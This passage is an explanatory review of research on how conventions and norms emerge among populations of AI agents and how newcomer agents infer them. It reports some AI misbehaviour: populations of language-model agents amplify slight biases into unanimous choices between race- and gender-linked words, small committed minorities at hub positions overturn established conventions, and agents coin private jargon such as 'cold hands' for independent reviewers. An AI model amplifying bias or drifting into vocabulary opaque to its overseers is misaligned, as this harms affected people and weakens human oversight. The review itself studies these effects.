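Testing one agent is therefore a poor way to predict what a population will do. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with much larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. To make this practical, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents. When copies of GPT-4o had to agree on "White" or "African", the share of runs in which "African" won rose with population size from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. Lucky early choices can decide the result in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides it every time.

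Interaction could even reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents to populations that had already agreed on a letter. Across models and letters, the critical mass needed to change the convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. It was larger when the population had settled on the letter favoured by the collective bias. In Llama 3.1, the bias was so strong that a population using the other letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

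### Networks and well-connected agents

In those experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rarely true of deployed agents. Passaro and colleagues took the simulated agents from Flint and colleagues and placed them on networks, usually with 10,000 agents. For three of the four models, agreement took longest when each agent had four neighbours. In the slowest case, it took 12 times as long as when everyone could meet. When agents using that same model had 16 neighbours, agreement took no more than 1.8 times as long for any word pair.

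Giving agents fixed neighbours sometimes helped them agree. Large Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. They again failed to agree when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting. Apparently, small groups have to agree first, which they can do only if the same agents keep meeting.

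The network also affected how easily committed agents could overturn a convention. On a network where a few agents, called hubs, had far more connections than the rest, the median critical mass was about 3% if the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they occupied the least connected positions. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent switches because of the partners it meets, since a committed hub appears in more agents' memories than a poorly connected agent does.

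In 432 runs with groups of 16 language-model agents, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*) found that longer memory could help or hinder coordination, depending on how the agents were connected. A memory length that works well in a fully mixed population may therefore be a poor choice for a fleet whose members mostly meet the same few others.

### Did the models already know the game?

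In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the language models may simply have repeated what they had learned about such experiments in training. They showed 14 models the rules of the game, without any history of play, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how play would develop. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation makes agents more likely to reuse a word that has just succeeded, so agreement is hardly surprising.

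Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that repeating a successful word is a standard part of the naming game and does not explain agreement across a population. If each pair kept using its first successful word, the words would differ between pairs. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and every answer was one player. If a model treats the game as having a single partner, it is not following a script for how populations converge.

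The other two results are stronger evidence. Knowing that coordination games tend to converge would not lead a model to favour M over Q after two failures. It also would not lead a population to give up an established convention when a minority persists with another, since the textbook advice is to keep doing what works.

The reply does not rule out that the models learned their way of playing, such as repeating a success and switching after a failure, from text about games. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing them on an entirely new game, but say that one of scientific interest would be hard to invent. They also mention that people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. This is a serious problem for anyone using the models as stand-ins for people. A designer who wants to know whether a group of these agents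 will agree can observe that they do, wherever the habit came from, but should not assume that the habit carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

### When agents see everyone's choice

Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (August 2026) reports on a *Science Advances* study of groups of up to 1,000 agents. An earlier version of the study is De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). The agents had less incentive to agree than those in the naming game but much more information. They had no memory and received no reward, and nobody asked them to agree. One at a time, each saw a list of all the other agents' current choices between two arbitrary options and then chose again.

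De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all the models followed the same formula. Let m be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of a large group favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent chooses that option with probability 77%. If all the agents updated at this rate, the split would become 77 to 23 and the lead would keep growing. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the lead shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1.

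For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each model had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

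These sizes do not apply to robots that learn only from their own encounters, because the agents in the experiment could see a list of everyone's choices. De Marzo told Öz that the results show only "a basic ingredient" of working together, and warned that agents that behave well individually could settle on a bad option through conformity. The experiment had no bad option, so it could not measure how often this would happen.

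### When agents exchange messages

Evidence from agents that write to one another can show whether conventions form outside simple games, but it shows little about coordination without communication, because these agents can propose a convention and explain it. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, a September 2026 article by Baronchelli, describes simulated worlds in which agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands" and used "the ledger remembers" to mean that past actions would count against someone. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. In contrast, *GlossoGen* (2026) found that agents' language changed only when they were under pressure to communicate more effectively. The two findings may be compatible, since long tasks and many messages could put agents under such pressure without a specific reward.

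*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (December 2026) tracked new names through more than 2.5 million messages by nearly 45,000 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names spread more often.

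These patterns do not prove that exposure caused adoption, because agents working on the same task would see the same names and need them anyway. In the follow-up experiments, which are closer to the naming game, agents made up labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels. As with the private conventions that arise in self-play, an agent that moved from one population to another would have to learn the local labels.

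## How a newcomer learns the rules in force

Unlike agents that are still forming a convention, an agent that joins an established group has to work out a rule the others already follow, by observing what they do and without being told what the rule is. Until it succeeds, its mistakes disrupt agents that coordinated well before it arrived.

### Weighing candidate rules

Suppose a new delivery robot joins a building where robots wait for a single charger. It considers two rules for who goes next: first come, first served (F) or lowest battery first (L). Bayesian inference lets it compare them:

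1. The robot starts with a prior, its belief before watching anyone. Most buildings it knows use F, so it gives F 70% and L 30%.
2. For each act it observes, it works out a likelihood, which is how probable the act would be under each rule. It assumes that robots follow the rule in force 90% of the time.
3. It multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

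P(L | act) = P(act | L)P(L) / [P(act | L)P(L) + P(act | F)P(F)].

If a robot with a low battery goes ahead of one that arrived earlier, the belief in L becomes 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 79%. A second such case raises it to 97%.

Signs of disapproval can reverse the meaning of an act. Suppose robots beep in protest at 80% of violations and, by mistake, at 5% of correct moves. The table shows what the newcomer believes after a single observation:

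| Observation | Likelihood under F | Likelihood under L | Belief in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later robot, with the lower battery, goes first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 79% |
| The same, and the other robot beeps | 0.08 | 0.045 | 19% |
| The earlier robot, which also has the lower battery, goes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |

The observation in the last row does not change the belief because both rules predict the same act. For the same reason, two drivers could learn different rules from the same twenty crossings.

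According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Cranefield and colleagues introduced this kind of test for norms. The test can find only a rule on the newcomer's list. If the building's actual rule is that the largest robot goes first, the newcomer will settle on whichever of its two wrong rules fits better.

### Assuming that the norms are shared

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan gave simulated agents a way to learn the norms in force. Each agent assumes that everyone pursues their own interests while following one shared set of norms. It also assumes that the others already know those norms, so it doesn't have to infer what each one believes.

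A newcomer looks for behaviour that self-interest does not explain. It uses a planner to estimate the value Q of each action available to another agent, and assumes the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q). Suppose walking past an apple has a value of 1, and picking it has a value of 2 if no norm forbids it and 0 if one does. The agent then walks past with probability 0.27 if there is no norm and 0.73 if there is. A newcomer that starts 10% sure of the norm is 23% sure after seeing one agent walk past, and 98% sure after seeing six.

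In the experiments, agents ate apples that grew back more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Five norms were in force. For example, agents must not take apples from another's territory, cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, and farmers must pay the cleaners in apples. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms, which can combine into about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, so it updated its belief in each norm separately.

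After watching three experienced agents for 300 steps, the newcomer had learned most of the five norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps agents need to learn norms by trial and error. But the newcomer's belief that farmers had a duty to pay averaged only 0.4. Farmers had to chase a cleaner to pay and often failed, which made it look as if they had no such duty.

The newcomer also believed in many norms that did not exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so more watching made this worse. For instance, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Updating its belief in each norm separately added to the problem, because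 the same behaviour could count as evidence for each of several overlapping norms.

Norms can outlast the agents that first followed them, because newcomers that learn a norm begin to follow it, and later newcomers can learn from their behavior. In a test with six agents that died and were replaced by inexperienced ones, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to disappear, even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and agents often abandoned long tasks halfway because they reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow.

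Norms also emerged among three learners with nobody experienced to copy. Each tried out norms it considered possible, the others took this as evidence, and their beliefs converged. Many of the resulting norms had no useful function, like the silly rules discussed earlier. The robot at the charger shows the same effect on a small scale, because it assumes that others know the norms. If it watches another newcomer choose at random, it still treats the choice as that of a robot that follows the rule 90% of the time. One such choice can raise its belief in L from 30% to 79%.

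### Adding a few observations to self-play

A newcomer needs less evidence if it can rule out most patterns of behaviour in advance. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) assumes that the group has already settled on an equilibrium. In the corridor game, that leaves two possible conventions, so the newcomer can tell which one is in force from a single observation.

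Listing every equilibrium is impractical in larger tasks. Their method instead trains agents in simulation by self-play and rewards them for agreeing with a few recorded acts of the real group. Each agent's training maximises

J(π) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where J(π) is the reward the agent expects in self-play and πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that its policy takes action a in situation s. The sum covers the recorded situations and the actions that group members took in them, and λ sets how much the records count.

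The records change where self-play ends up. Suppose an agent starts with a random side for each of three corridors, and its partner must choose one side for the whole building. The partner's best reply is the side the agent uses in most corridors, and the agent then adopts that side everywhere. Half of the eight possible starting policies lead to keeping right. If the agent has one record of the group keeping right in the first corridor and starts by doing the same there, three quarters of its possible starting policies lead to keeping right. With such records from two corridors, all of them do. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes this as growing the convention's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning reaches it. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved for a class of games that starting from policies that match the records never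 shrinks the basin, and that some records enlarge it.

They tested the method in three tasks:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents crossed a grid, gaining 1 for each goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty recorded acts, two per agent, were enough to bring a newcomer to the right convention.
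- **Language.** A speaker used some of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes. A fairly small number of records let the newcomer learn the code in use.
- **Stag hunt.** Two agents each got 5 if they stepped on a stag together, or 1 for a plant gathered alone. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting. With a moderate number of records from agents that hunted, a newcomer often learned to hunt too.

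In these tasks, imitating the records without self-play was enough only for the speaker, which just had to match three landmarks to three symbols. A listener trained only by imitation did very badly because it also had to move to the landmark. In the stag hunt, the newcomer learned a better convention than it would have found by itself. However, the method needs the records before training, and an agent that moves to a group with a different convention has to train again.

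### Partners it has never met

An agent that must adapt on arrival needs a policy that already covers several conventions. The field of ad hoc teamwork studies this problem, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes as collaborating with new teammates without prior coordination. The designer controls only the newcomer. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and a formal definition by Peter Stone and colleagues in 2010. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that nearly all the research assumes the newcomer and its teammates share one reward, which leaves out most of the conflicts that norms and sanctions deal with.

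Designers usually begin by creating a varied set of training partners. One common method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains agents through self-play from many random starting points and saves unfinished versions of each, so the set includes both novices and experts. The designers then train the newcomer with partners from this set and test it with partners it has never encountered.

Suppose the newcomer will pass the same robot 20 times in the corridor game, and half its training partners always keep right while the other half always keep left. The newcomer can learn to choose a side at random the first time and then match its partner. It averages 0 on the first pass and 1 on each of the other 19, for a total of 19. An agent trained by ordinary self-play would score 20 with half these partners and −20 with the rest.

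To allow for weak partners, researchers often divide the newcomer's score by the best score anyone could achieve with the same partner. That best score is difficult to find. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark, reports that the usual estimate, which comes from training one agent with that partner, is often too low, which would make newcomers look better than they are. It also compared methods across three kinds of task and found that none was consistently best. Giving the agent a separate model of its teammate helped mainly in tasks with roles.

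Success also depends on the training partners. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that existing methods need the partners' policies, recordings of their behaviour or a way to generate them in advance. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), agents that learn from populations of training partners are often tied to one task and adapt little beyond what they saw in training.

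### ConventionPlay: when to follow and when to lead

These agents learn to follow their partner's convention. If every training partner sticks to one convention, the newcomer never learns that a partner might switch, so it accepts a poor convention even when both agents know a better one. Two such followers may also wait for each other forever. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) addresses this by training the newcomer with partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others.

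Their method first trains 30 or 40 agents separately by self-play, pairs each with every other, and records the scores in a cross-play matrix. With four agents, the matrix might look like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

A and B do well and badly with the same partners, so their rows are similar, and so are those of C and D. A clustering program therefore finds two conventions, one worth about 10 and the other about 6. The training then continues:

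1. The program picks a random set of conventions, at least two but never all of them.
2. It trains an agent to work well with partners that follow any convention in the set. This produces a partner with limited abilities.
3. It repeats this with other sets to produce a range of such partners.
4. It trains the final agent with both these adaptable partners and the original inflexible ones. The final agent has a memory, so it can respond to what its partner has done so far.

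The final agent learns to influence its partner even though it gets no reward for influence itself. It learns this because it scores higher when it tries a valuable convention, sees whether the partner joins in, and gives way if the partner doesn't.

Whether such a probe is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose a partner starts with a convention worth 4 per round, a better one is worth 10, and a mismatch is worth nothing. An agent that follows the partner for 20 rounds earns 80. If the agent instead tries the better convention for the first three rounds, it earns nothing in those rounds, then 170 over the other 17 if the partner switches or 68 if the partner does not. Probing is therefore better if the chance of a switch is above about 12%. In a five-round game, a three-round probe can at best break even.

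Sriraman and colleagues compared ConventionPlay with several earlier methods on three tasks. In the first, two agents had to match one of eight actions over 20 rounds. In the second, they had to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they built an object by one of five routes, which required switching tools and handing the object over. The table shows the results when every convention had a different value. Scores are percentages of each task's maximum, which many pairs could not reach because the partner did not know the best convention.

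| Task | Partner | Best earlier method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Inflexible | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching actions | Adaptable | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Inflexible | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptable | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Inflexible | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptable | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The difference was greatest in Task-Relay, where pairs that used the earlier methods tended to wait for each other to commit. ConventionPlay again scored highest in all three tasks when tested with adaptable partners written by hand, independently of the training procedure.

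Probing lowers the score if the partner cannot change. When the partner always played the worst action in the matching game, most earlier methods matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. The loss was usually small, but in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with inflexible partners, compared with 81.3 for the best earlier method.

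The clustering step was useful by itself. Self-play produces some conventions much more often than others, so an agent that trains with the raw population gets little practice with the rare ones. In a variant of the matching game, when the researchers gave each convention equal weight, scores with an evenly mixed set of partners rose by up to 40%.

The tests involved only two agents and five to eight conventions, and the researchers told the clustering program how many to look for. The method also groups agents only by their scores. In tasks where the two agents must take different roles, two agents with the same habits may fail together, but one of the two clustering methods assumes they won't. None of the partners were people. Sriraman and colleagues argue that people settle on conventions from personal history, so an agent should be ready for many conventions instead of avoiding arbitrary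 ones, as Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning do. But a failed probe in these games wastes only a little time, while a car that tests whether oncoming traffic would switch sides risks a crash.

### NormGym: learning an arbitrary norm

Language models have already learned many human norms, so testing them on those cannot show whether they can learn a new one. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms. A newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents and must reach two goals in turn, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It can break the norm, but any agent that does so gets a red X that everyone can see for one step.

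The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. At each step, it sees where everyone is and who has violated the norm, chooses a move, and writes down what it thinks the norm is. At least one of the others ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. It then uses its last written belief in six tests: three in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in another place, such as a library or a bank. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm.

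A newcomer passes a test if it reaches both goals without a violation. These are the pass rates in the café, as percentages:

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best human | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure (11) | Never move on two turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 100 | 84.8 |
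| Coordination (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 88 | 91.7 |
| Allocation (11) | Use the door for your shirt colour | 30.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 84.8 |
| All 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 88 | 90.7 |

Opus 5 did best of the seven models. In the unfamiliar places it passed 51.3% of tests, so most of what it had learned carried over. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 24.0% in the café, and the four smaller models passed almost none.

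The main difficulty was discovering the norm. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed twice as many tests when the researchers told it the norm. The human figure is less informative about ordinary ability because the researchers kept only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so each result was roughly the best of four attempts. The researchers wanted to show that people could solve the task.

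Trial and error alone was much worse. Li and colleagues trained separate programs on each norm for a million steps, penalizing violations. The programs passed at most 12.7% of tests in the café. They spent more than half their steps waiting, which avoids violations but reaches no goals.

The written beliefs show what the language models learned from. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept violating the norm. Beliefs improved most after a model received a red X itself, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all when others behaved correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw others make 173 such moves without a red X, but revised this belief only when it received one itself. Every violation in NormGym brings a red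 X, so the first of those moves should have been enough to reject the rule. Most human participants, in contrast, reported relying on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

Like the agents that learned from apple pickers, the language models inferred norms that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were unsupported additions, such as areas to keep out of, and another 29% only restated the task. Some of its successes therefore came from a belief that included the right norm among several wrong ones. But the models did not succeed simply by copying the other agents. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave the other agents an extra, unrelated habit. The model still passed every test for six of them.

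Fine-tuning helped only slightly. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version learned to choose permitted actions and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. Its accuracy on these exercises rose from 39.7% to 70.2%, even for norms it had not trained on. But its pass rate in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' conduct. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

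Real groups would probably be harder to join than those in NormGym, where the norm never changes, a sanction immediately follows every violation, and all the other agents follow scripts. People often let a violation pass or show disapproval later, which would make it harder to tell what the disapproval was for.

### Giving an agent human norms as principles

If agents learn norms poorly from observation, researchers can extract the norms from human behaviour and state them explicitly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, did this for a pedestrian and a car meeting at a crossing. They recorded 3,456 encounters between pairs drawn from 96 participants, who controlled only their own speed. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gained 50 points. After a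 collision, the driver's score was −100 and the pedestrian's was −150.

By comparing good encounters with bad ones, the researchers arrived at three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good encounters, it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers measured uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p over three outcomes: pedestrian first, car first and collision. It is 1.58 if all three are equally likely and about 0.57 if their probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%.
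- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other yields. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In good encounters, the two angles add up to about 90°. A lower total means that both are pushing ahead, and a higher one that both are holding back.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first.

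Yang and colleagues put these principles into the prompts of five language models and compared the models' behavior with recordings of people. Most of the models had a higher collision risk than people when the prompts only described the task. When the prompts included the principles, no model had a higher collision risk than people, and only GPT-5.4-Mini was more hesitant than people about going first.

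Each encounter lasted about six seconds, which was too short for language models to play live. The researchers instead trained small, fast programs to imitate the decisions of one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each prompt. When these programs played with people, the pair's total score with the principles was nearly four times as high as with the plain prompt, and 43% higher than when two people played together. However, the plain prompt was a weak baseline, since a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions first came within 12% of the principles' score.

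Copying people directly did not work as well. In games between programs, no program trained on the human recordings matched the one with the principles. A program trained only on the best encounters did worse than those also trained on poor ones, probably because it never learned how to recover from a bad start.

Advantage awareness mattered most when a program played against a copy of itself. It let each copy tell from positions and speeds which of them should go first. Without it, the copies had no good way to decide who should yield, which is the problem that roles solve for identical robots.

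In this study, the researchers worked out the norms from thousands of encounters and stated them, which was the part that was hardest for the models in NormGym. The agent only had to apply the norms. Designers can do the same if they know where an agent will work and can study the people there first. An agent that arrives somewhere nobody has studied still has to learn the norms by watching.
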